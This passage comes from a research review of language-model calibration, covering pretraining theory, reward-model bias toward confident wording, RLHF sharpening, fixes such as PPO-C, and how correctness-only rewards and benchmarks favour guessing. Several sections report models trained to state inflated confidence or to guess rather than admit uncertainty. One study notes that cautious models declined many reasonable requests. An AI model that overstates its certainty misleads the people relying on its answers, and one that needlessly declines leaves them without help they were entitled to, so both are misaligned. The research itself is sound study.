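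Much of the improvement comes from lower confidence overall, which helps on hard tests and can hurt on easy ones. On expert physics, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.556 to 0.167. On college biology, where it got almost 90% of the questions right, its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.171.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that confidence was usually somewhat better calibrated after a model had answered than before, with the largest gains in mathematics. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Xu and colleagues asked for one number per ten questions, a different task from rating a single question. *CALIBER* (2026) adds that before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached. A comparison of families that asks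 one model before and another after would therefore measure two different things.

Exact wording seems to matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the stability of stated confidence at 0.986 under rewordings of the question prompt and 0.913 under rewordings of the request for confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the request on 100 questions and found that the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. However, a wording that raised every score by ten points would change ECE without affecting the correlation.

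The answer format has a much larger effect, mostly through accuracy. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gave models short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, first without answer options and then with four. With the options, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 and its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 80% without options to 77% with them.

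Even the way answers are graded can change how models rank. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared four small open models and at first found that Mistral's confidence was the most informative. A check against human graders then showed that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and it fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was.

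### Differences that accuracy cannot explain

Many published comparisons of models don't control for accuracy. Yang and colleagues name four from 2025, led by Zeng, Mei, Yoon and Lacombe. Chhikara also uses raw ECE, as do Ghosh and Panday, who suggest that Anthropic's training may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in their comparison. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks 15 leading models by raw Brier score, from Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.103 to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

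A conclusion about calibration can be correct even if the study didn't control for accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 75.4% against 80.9%, and still had the lower ECE, 0.122 against 0.185. At the same confidence, lower accuracy would have raised Haiku's ECE, so its lead must come from its lower confidence, which averaged 86.0% against Gemini's 99.5%. *ConfidenceBench* likewise found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Low accuracy alone also doesn't explain a Brier score of 0.367, since a model that states 50% for every answer gets 0.25 however often it is wrong.

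Yang and colleagues' experiments can't settle how much of the difference between families comes from accuracy, because they tested only open models and made corrected comparisons only within the same series. The experiments show that raw rankings are unreliable, but not that families have the same habits.

Models also differ in discrimination, which doesn't automatically improve with accuracy. Psychologists often adjust it for performance with a ratio called meta-d′/d′, which compares discrimination with how well the person does the task itself. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the ratio for AI systems, but acknowledges recent doubts about whether it is independent of performance. Cacioli dropped the ratio because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions don't offer.

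Cacioli calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known. On TriviaQA, token probability removed 30% of that uncertainty for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 15% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma was more accurate. Four models are too few to conclude much about families, but in these results higher accuracy didn't bring more informative confidence.

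Differences in abstention are the hardest to explain by accuracy. On SimpleQA without answer options, Chhikara found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had almost the same accuracy, 5.6% and 5.5%, and the same ECE, 0.799, but Llama left 19% of the questions unanswered and Gemma 33%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 differed similarly on AA-Omniscience. Both pairs had similar accuracy on the same questions, so the difference lies in how readily each model guesses.

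## The case that pretraining calibrates a model and later training undoes it

One long-standing explanation attributes the calibration differences that remain between models after controlling for accuracy to the training that follows pretraining. According to this view, learning to predict text makes a base model calibrated as a side effect, and the training that turns it into an assistant then damages that calibration.

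The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical explanation of why pretraining favours one form of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended a similar argument from single tokens to whole answers. If this view is right, every developer's models are calibrated after pretraining, and the differences between finished products arise later.

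### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining lowers, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. Suppose that, after a certain kind of question, the next token is "B" 60% of the time and "C" the rest. If the model gives "B" probability q and "C" the remainder, its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

This is about 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 0.67 at q = 0.6, which is the minimum.

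The best possible model would be calibrated, but no real model is the best possible, so the argument for base models rests on the weaker claim that pretraining should correct simple miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 90% to its answers on thousands of questions and gets 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by giving those answers 60% instead, which would make it calibrated on these questions without teaching it any new facts. Pretraining keeps changing the network in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it should find an improvement this simple.

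Kalai and colleagues work this out for one kind of rescaling. They consider all the plausible texts a model could write, and call A the set of texts to which it gives more than a certain probability. Let p̂(A) be the share of the model's own output that falls in A, and p(A) the share of real text that does. Their measure of miscalibration is the difference:

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then adjust all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The loss changes by

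ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A)) − p(A) ln s.

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), so its size is δ. If 50% of the model's output falls in A but only 40% of real text does, the slope is 0.1, and reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 2/3, which brings the model's share down to 40%. When the shares already match, this rescaling cannot lower the loss. Any network flexible enough to approximate the rescaling should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

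A small δ is a much weaker property than a low ECE, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares the model with real text at only one threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing about language.

### From tokens to whole answers

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so calibrated token probabilities give calibrated answers. On an open question, the probability of one answer is split across different strings of tokens, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a form of sampling confidence that ignores differences in wording. They sample many replies and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model is counted as right if that group has the right answer.

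The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain type would lower its loss. One such adjustment is to make every reply in the largest group less likely whenever that group has 70% of the probability. They only conjecture that real base models meet this condition, based on partial proofs and experiments.

The conjecture applies only under several conditions. One is that the model trains on cross-entropy, as in pretraining and instruction tuning but not in RLHF, DPO or training on correctness rewards. The theory gives no reason to expect these other methods to preserve calibration, though it doesn't predict that they must harm it. Another condition is that the questions resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

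Developers must also stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues use this condition to answer the objection that image classifiers also train on cross-entropy, yet Guo and colleagues found them overconfident in 2017. They reply that people who train image classifiers care mostly about the number of errors and often continue after the loss on unseen images has started to rise.

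The most restrictive condition is that, before writing the first word, the network must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed, though not which answer is right. To make Paris a less likely answer overall, it has to lower the probability of several possible openings, and doing that correctly requires some estimate of which answer each opening leads to.

The researchers tested this condition by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. From the question alone, the add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Poor calibration appeared only in models whose answers were hard to predict. The add-on never saw the correct answers, so its success can't come from knowing which questions the model got right.

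### The evidence from base models

OpenAI's GPT-4 report has two calibration plots, one from before post-training and one from after. Both use a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, and the finished model's was 0.074. The plots are more than three years old and cover one model. They compare only the start and end of post-training, so they can't show which stage raised the error.

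*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the same comparison for six open models, again using MMLU and the probabilities of all four answer letters.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, finished | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 68% | 73% |
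| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 73% | 74% |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated, although higher accuracy alone would have lowered the ECE of an overconfident model.

The base models' ECEs span a range of about 0.06, compared with 0.31 for the finished models, although the Gemma 3 27B base model has more than twice the ECE of either Qwen3 base model. A base model's ECE is also a poor predictor of its ECE after post-training. The two Qwen3 base models have almost the same ECE, but after post-training the smaller one has an ECE of 0.242 and the larger one 0.137.

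Nakkiran and colleagues ran by far the broadest test, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with each question asked 50 times. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. One exception was the smallest Qwen2.5 model when it answered grade-school mathematics problems in full sentences, and the add-on also had trouble predicting its answers. Many of the finished models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

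A method for correcting finished models also provides some indirect evidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes how to adjust a finished model's confidence using a base model as the reference, without an answer key. Small base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all improved the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. We would expect this if base models from different developers are all calibrated. But it is weaker evidence than a direct test, since almost any reference with lower confidence would help a badly overconfident model.

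### How far this clears pretraining

If base models from every developer are calibrated, pretraining can't explain why the finished models differ. The evidence supports this inference well for open models that give short, direct answers, when confidence is measured as token probability or sampling confidence. The evidence gets weaker as the test conditions get closer to how people use the leading models.

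The evidence on whether model size affects calibration is mixed. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, and one found that longer pretraining also helped. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such pattern for answers grouped by meaning. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers rarely publish training details, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly. In the MMLU results above, the larger model has a slightly lower ECE in the Llama and Qwen3 pairs and a higher one in the Gemma pair. Even if size matters, these differences are too small to account for the spread among finished models.

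OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives a reason why a small model needn't be worse calibrated than a large one. A model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Stated confidence is a bigger problem for the inference. When researchers asked the six base models in the table for a percentage, the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52. Pretraining teaches a model how people write about certainty, but nothing in it ties a written percentage to the model's own chance of being right. The finished models did worse, at 0.41 to 0.71, so later training harmed the calibration of stated confidence, which was already poor. Comparisons such as the one between Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rest entirely on stated confidence,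 and pretraining doesn't give either model a calibrated percentage that later training could preserve.

Reasoning also breaks the calibration of base models, without any further training. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through mathematics problems before answering, the models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of them. The theory predicts this kind of failure, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the working. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they might not inherit their base model's calibration even if post-training didn't harm it. But reasoning made the base models underconfident, so it can't by itself explain why most chat models are overconfident.

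Base models are miscalibrated in a different way when they write long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average loss on human text with the entropy of its own writing, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. They tested base models from four series, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia passages, stories and code. The entropy was higher than the loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Errors probably build up because each odd word choice becomes part of the context for the next choice.

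Larger models were hardly better at this in ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data. In long texts, instruction tuning corrects this error from pretraining by lowering the entropy, but in the largest models it lowers the entropy so far that it produces the opposite error.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination either. Nakkiran and colleagues measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether pretraining leaves some model families better able to distinguish facts they have learned from facts they haven't. If so, pretraining could still explain part of the difference in hallucination rates on a test such as AA-Omniscience.

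The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the base models of their leading products or publish calibration results in their place. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. The claim that pretraining leaves every closed model family calibrated therefore rests on the GPT-4 plots, the results for open models and the theory. The theory should apply to closed models too, since it depends on the training objective and not on the developer, but outsiders can't check this.

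### What pretraining does explain

Pretraining largely determines how much a model knows, and so how often it meets a question it can't answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) shows how much a model's knowledge can change during training. It compares saved versions of Olmo 3 7B on 4,998 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Between the version 40% of the way through training and the final one, 559 answers went from wrong to right and 237 from right to wrong, a net gain of 322 right answers, or about six points of accuracy.

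Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated base model must produce false statements at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other information and can learn it only from its training data.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the next birthdays will be new to the model. A calibrated base model gives unfamiliar birthdays about 20% probability, but it has no basis for choosing the dates, so nearly all of them are wrong. Kalai and colleagues later extended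 the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their lower bound on the error rate is the share of facts that appear only once, minus δ and some terms that are small when there are many possible wrong answers and much training data.

Kalai and Vempala found no similar statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training text, such as the titles of well-known books and articles, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. A base model should therefore guess less often if its training text repeats more of the obscure facts. This could partly explain why accuracy differs between families.

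The bound complicates the view that later training "undoes" calibration, because a model that makes few errors despite many one-off facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but its output looks nothing like the text a base model learns to imitate. An assistant that declines unfamiliar questions departs from that text in the same way, yet it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Some of the departure from pretraining is therefore an improvement, and a large δ in a finished model is not in itself a sign of damage.

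How readily a model guesses at the limit of its knowledge is a separate matter, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI gives a starker example from two of its own small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 24% and 22%. But o4-mini declined only 1% and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

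## The case that human-preference rewards pay for sounding sure

Preference training could affect both how readily a model guesses and how sure it sounds. The usual argument is that people tend to choose the more confident of two answers, so a reward model trained on their choices gives confident wording higher scores. The chat model is trained to raise its score, so it learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this process causes confident falsehoods, but it reports no new experiment. Other researchers have tested each step separately, mostly on open models.

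### How people judge confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They instructed several language models to answer in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers.

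Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also seem more assertive. The cautious tone also made the models decline 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. In another part of the study, declining a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, including factual errors.

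Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen answers, at 2.72% against 2.95%. So annotators preferred plain statements to claims of certainty, and liked hedged answers least. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. These differences are small, and some may arise because answers that hedge are also worse in other ways.

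But a model can seem more confident to its users just by dropping its hedges. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening words of a chatbot's answer to a hard question about a capital city, then had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was a plain statement, about as often as when it expressed certainty, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

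### How reward models score confidence

The evidence for the second step is stronger, because researchers can keep an answer fixed and change only the confidence attached to it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using RewardBench, a standard set of paired better and worse answers. They added an instruction to end each reply with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random score themselves, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

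Every reward model in the study tended to score the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, even for the worse answer in each pair. When the researchers gave the better answer low confidence and the worse answer high confidence, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than before. The bias varied in size between reward models, and it was weaker but still present without the instruction to give a confidence score.

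Leng and colleagues point out that datasets for training reward models rarely contain requests for a numerical confidence. The bias towards high numbers is therefore probably a side effect of preferences about ordinary wording.

Newer reward models have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of right answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. With the hedge, the reward models picked the right answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points and a range of 9.4 to 30.6. On MMLU, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 46% of the time.

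The smallest drop was in an older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested two years earlier. That model was poor at recognising right answers even without a hedge, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its smaller drop doesn't show that the bias has grown since then.

### Whether the trained model becomes more confident

The last step is the hardest to establish. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The base model and the instruction-tuned model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the model trained with RLHF did the reverse. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between them.

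Leng and colleagues compared open models before and after preference training. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence scores varied, but after training with either PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for RLHF) or DPO, most were near the top of the scale.

This shift did not always worsen calibration. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after ordinary PPO in nine of twelve comparisons, although they conclude that ordinary PPO raises it. The table below covers the six comparisons in which the model answered directly, without reasoning first. Average confidence is calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact only if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

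| Test | Accuracy, before and after PPO | ECE, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 12%, 11% | 0.861, 0.884 | 98.3%, 99.4% |
| Science | 87%, 91% | 0.093, 0.068 | 96.6%, 97.9% |
| Common sense | 72%, 76% | 0.208, 0.173 | 92.6%, 93.7% |
| Common misconceptions | 41%, 47% | 0.461, 0.425 | 87.3%, 89.0% |
| Counting objects | 48%, 49% | 0.505, 0.508 | 98.8%, 99.9% |
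| Professional knowledge | 48%, 50% | 0.431, 0.408 | 91.1%, 91.2% |

By this calculation, average confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but only by about one point. ECE usually fell because accuracy rose more. For Mistral 7B, the other model the team trained, ECE for direct answers never changed by more than two points. PPO did raise the models' stated confidence, as the argument predicts, but they were already extremely overconfident after instruction tuning. This fits other studies in which RLHF adds little harm.

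### Sharpening, which needs no bias

Preference training could also cause overconfidence without any preference for confident wording. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model it started from. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, r(y) is the reward for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible policy, r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the total. Solving for π gives

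π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the reward for the first is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by exp(2), or about 7.39. The first answer's share rises from 60% to 0.6 × 7.39 ÷ (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4), or about 92%, although the model has no new evidence about the question.

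With a strong penalty (β = 2), the same reward gap would produce 71%, and with a weak one (β = 0.1), more than 99.99%. The formula uses only the gap divided by β, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving β. In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of 1 means that people are predicted to choose the first answer about 73% of the time, so even a moderate preference can turn into near-certainty when β is small.

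If the reward model is good at identifying right answers, the chat model's accuracy rises along with its confidence, and some of the extra confidence is justified. If the reward model merely favors the same answers as the reference model, the chat model is still right 60% of the time on such questions but is now 92% confident. Whether sharpening hurts calibration depends on how well the reward model identifies right answers compared with how large the reward gap is relative to β.

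DPO has the same optimum. Leng and colleagues write its implicit reward as β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)), and solving this for π gives the formula above. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers widens. If every comparison in the data favours the same answer, the loss alone never stops the model from becoming more certain.

Sharpening acts directly on token probability and sampling confidence, and it can also magnify a small bias in stated confidence. Suppose the reference model writes "90%" and "60%" equally often after a certain kind of answer, and the reward model scores the 90% version higher by 0.2. With β at 0.05, the value Leng and colleagues used to train Mistral 7B, the optimal policy writes "90%" about 98% of the time. Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, so this figure is a theoretical limit.

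Direct evidence of sharpening is harder to find. The rise in GPT-4's ECE fits the theory, but it was measured across all of post-training. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, isolated one stage by running PPO with an ordinary reward model on two small models and two sets of arithmetic problems. ECE, based on token probabilities, rose in all four combinations of model and problem set.

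These results don't support sharpening very well. Accuracy fell in all four cases, which by itself raises the ECE of an overconfident model. That explanation fits Google's Gemma 2 2B least well, because its accuracy on the easier problems stayed at 98% while its ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127. But a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by only about two percentage points on average, so most of that 0.127 must be underconfidence, the opposite of what sharpening predicts.

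### Why this could make model families differ

Many of a developer's choices could change how strongly these effects act on its models, starting with the instructions it gives annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that annotators may all value honesty but disagree about what it means, and may judge by superficial features when short of time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people may want a cautious answer on a safety-critical matter but dislike one in casual conversation. A company that pays annotators to check facts and credit admitted doubt will therefore collect different data from one that asks them to quickly pick the more helpful answer.

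The resulting reward models can score hedged answers very differently. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one by the Allen Institute and the other by the Skywork team. They gave both models pairs of wrong answers that were identical except that one included a hedge. On a set of questions with plausible wrong options, the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time, and Skywork's did so only 8% of the time. Because the two share an underlying model, the difference probably comes from how each team trained its reward model. The gap was much smaller on grade-school mathematics, where both models scored the hedged version lower at least 94% of the time.

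Finished models also show early signs of such differences. Hosking and colleagues found that, among answers of equal rated quality, those from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

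Developers also choose how strong to make the drift penalty and when to stop training, so two developers could use the same annotators and reward model and still produce models that differ in confidence.

Outsiders generally don't know what guidelines, reward models and penalties were used to train the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. None of the reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed compares calibration before and after preference training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) write in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that even the people who use feedback data often don't clearly understand what it encodes.

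Preference training is too flexible an explanation because, with inputs such as guidelines and reward models hidden, it could account for almost any ranking. It could explain why Google and Anthropic changed places on AA-Omniscience within a year, since a developer can change its guidelines or reward model between releases without pretraining a new model.

### Preference training that rewards honest doubt

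Preference training doesn't have to reward certainty, because developers decide what counts as a better answer. For example, the annotation instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) include a rating of whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. They distinguish between an answer that expresses only vague doubt and one that makes mistakes but indicates precisely where it might be wrong.

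Leng and colleagues devised two repairs for PPO. Neither needs an answer key.

- **PPO-M** changes the reward model. The researchers attach high and low confidence scores to both answers in each preference pair, then train the reward model to favour high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.
- **PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left, and compares that score with a running average. The final reward is score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5), with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

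Under PPO-C, if an answer scores one point above the average, stating 90% confidence raises its reward by 0.8 and stating 20% lowers it by 0.6. If the answer scores one point below the average, stating 90% lowers the reward by 0.8 and stating 20% raises it by 0.6.

The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B on direct answers after each kind of training, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
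|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.884 (11%) | 0.839 (12%) | 0.803 (10%) |
| Science | 0.068 (91%) | 0.027 (90%) | 0.032 (91%) |
| Common sense | 0.173 (76%) | 0.121 (77%) | 0.046 (77%) |
| Common misconceptions | 0.425 (47%) | 0.399 (47%) | 0.349 (45%) |
| Counting objects | 0.508 (49%) | 0.479 (51%) | 0.441 (51%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 (50%) | 0.385 (50%) | 0.332 (48%) |

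Both repairs lowered ECE on every test and changed accuracy by less than three points. They did not consistently improve discrimination. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.49 and 0.61 with the repairs, compared with 0.49 to 0.65 after ordinary PPO. The repairs mostly lowered the models' stated confidence and did little to make it better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

The design of the rewards may partly explain this. Both repairs judge an answer by the reward model's score, so they tie confidence to that score rather than to truth. PPO-C's bonus also grows linearly with stated confidence, so a model does best by stating 100% when its answer is likely to score above the average and 0% when it is likely to score below it. A proper scoring rule would instead favour stating the true probability.

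When Leng and colleagues increased the multiplier in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2, the model became better calibrated but slightly worse at conversation. Its ECE on the common-sense questions fell from 0.155 to 0.046, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 8.03 to 7.87. A developer that cares most about chat rankings would have some reason to choose the lower setting.

The team also adapted PPO-M to DPO and applied it to a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through DPO. On direct answers, ECE fell on five of the six tests, and AUROC rose on all six. On the common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051. But some of the improvement came from the extra training data. Ordinary DPO on the same answer pairs, without any confidence scores, reduced that ECE to 0.116 and also lowered ECE on the other five tests. Those pairs came from filtered datasets, mostly chosen for a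 clear difference in quality between the two answers. So even conventional preference training can improve calibration with suitable data.

Fein and colleagues found an easier repair for reward models. They took the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and removed that component whenever the model scored an answer. In the four newer models, this brought the penalty for hedging a right answer to within two points of zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a chat model with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is still untested.

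Van Niekerk and colleagues used the model's own confidence as the preference. For each question, the model wrote ten worked solutions. The researchers ranked these by the average probability gap between the most likely token and the runner-up across the final answer, and trained a reward model to prefer the more confident solutions. After PPO with this reward model, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.078 on the easier arithmetic problems, compared with 0.127 after PPO with an ordinary reward model.

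Rewarding confidence can improve calibration. One reason is that more confident solutions are more often right, so this training can also raise accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, went from 54% to 61% on common-sense questions, and its ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.196. Another reason is that some models start out underconfident. Gemma 2 2B answered 97% of a set of easy science questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.161, which must be nearly all underconfidence. Training it with PPO to be more confident lowered its ECE to 0.051, but DPO on preferences built the same way raised it to 0.188.

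## The case that rewards for correct answers alone pay for guessing

When training rewards only correct final answers, human preferences don't affect the score, so confident wording gets no extra reward. But "I don't know" gets no reward either, while a guess has some chance of being right. Critics argue that this teaches models to guess.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, and a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

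p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero when

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

With no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. That threshold rises to 50% with k = 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and to 75% with k = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average without a penalty, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with k = 1, and 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 with k = 3. A model that maximises its expected score should give this answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third, although the chance of being right is the same in all three.

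Training on correctness rewards normally uses k = 0. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question: one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. The group method that the Olmo team used subtracts this average from each reward, so the right answer gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. Training therefore discourages the abstention as much as a wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on training. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right. Even a 10% chance per guess is often enough, because eight guesses then include at least one right answer 57% of the time.

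The reward for an answer is the same whether the model states 30% or 99% confidence in it, so if training raises stated confidence, it does so as a side effect.

The reward does, however, affect sampling confidence. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that splits its answers in the same proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives A scores 0.6. The reward therefore favors the second model, which has a sampling confidence of 100% but an accuracy of 60%.

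### Benchmarks that grade the same way

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from training rewards to the tests that developers use to compare models. They looked at ten prominent tests from four leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which consists of software repair tasks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations might get a 5 or 6.

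A model that always guesses scores higher on nearly all of these tests than a model with the same knowledge that admits uncertainty. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so they tend to end up with the model that guesses, even if they also run a separate test for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question in the main tests state the penalty for a mistake. A good model would then abstain more as the penalty rises.

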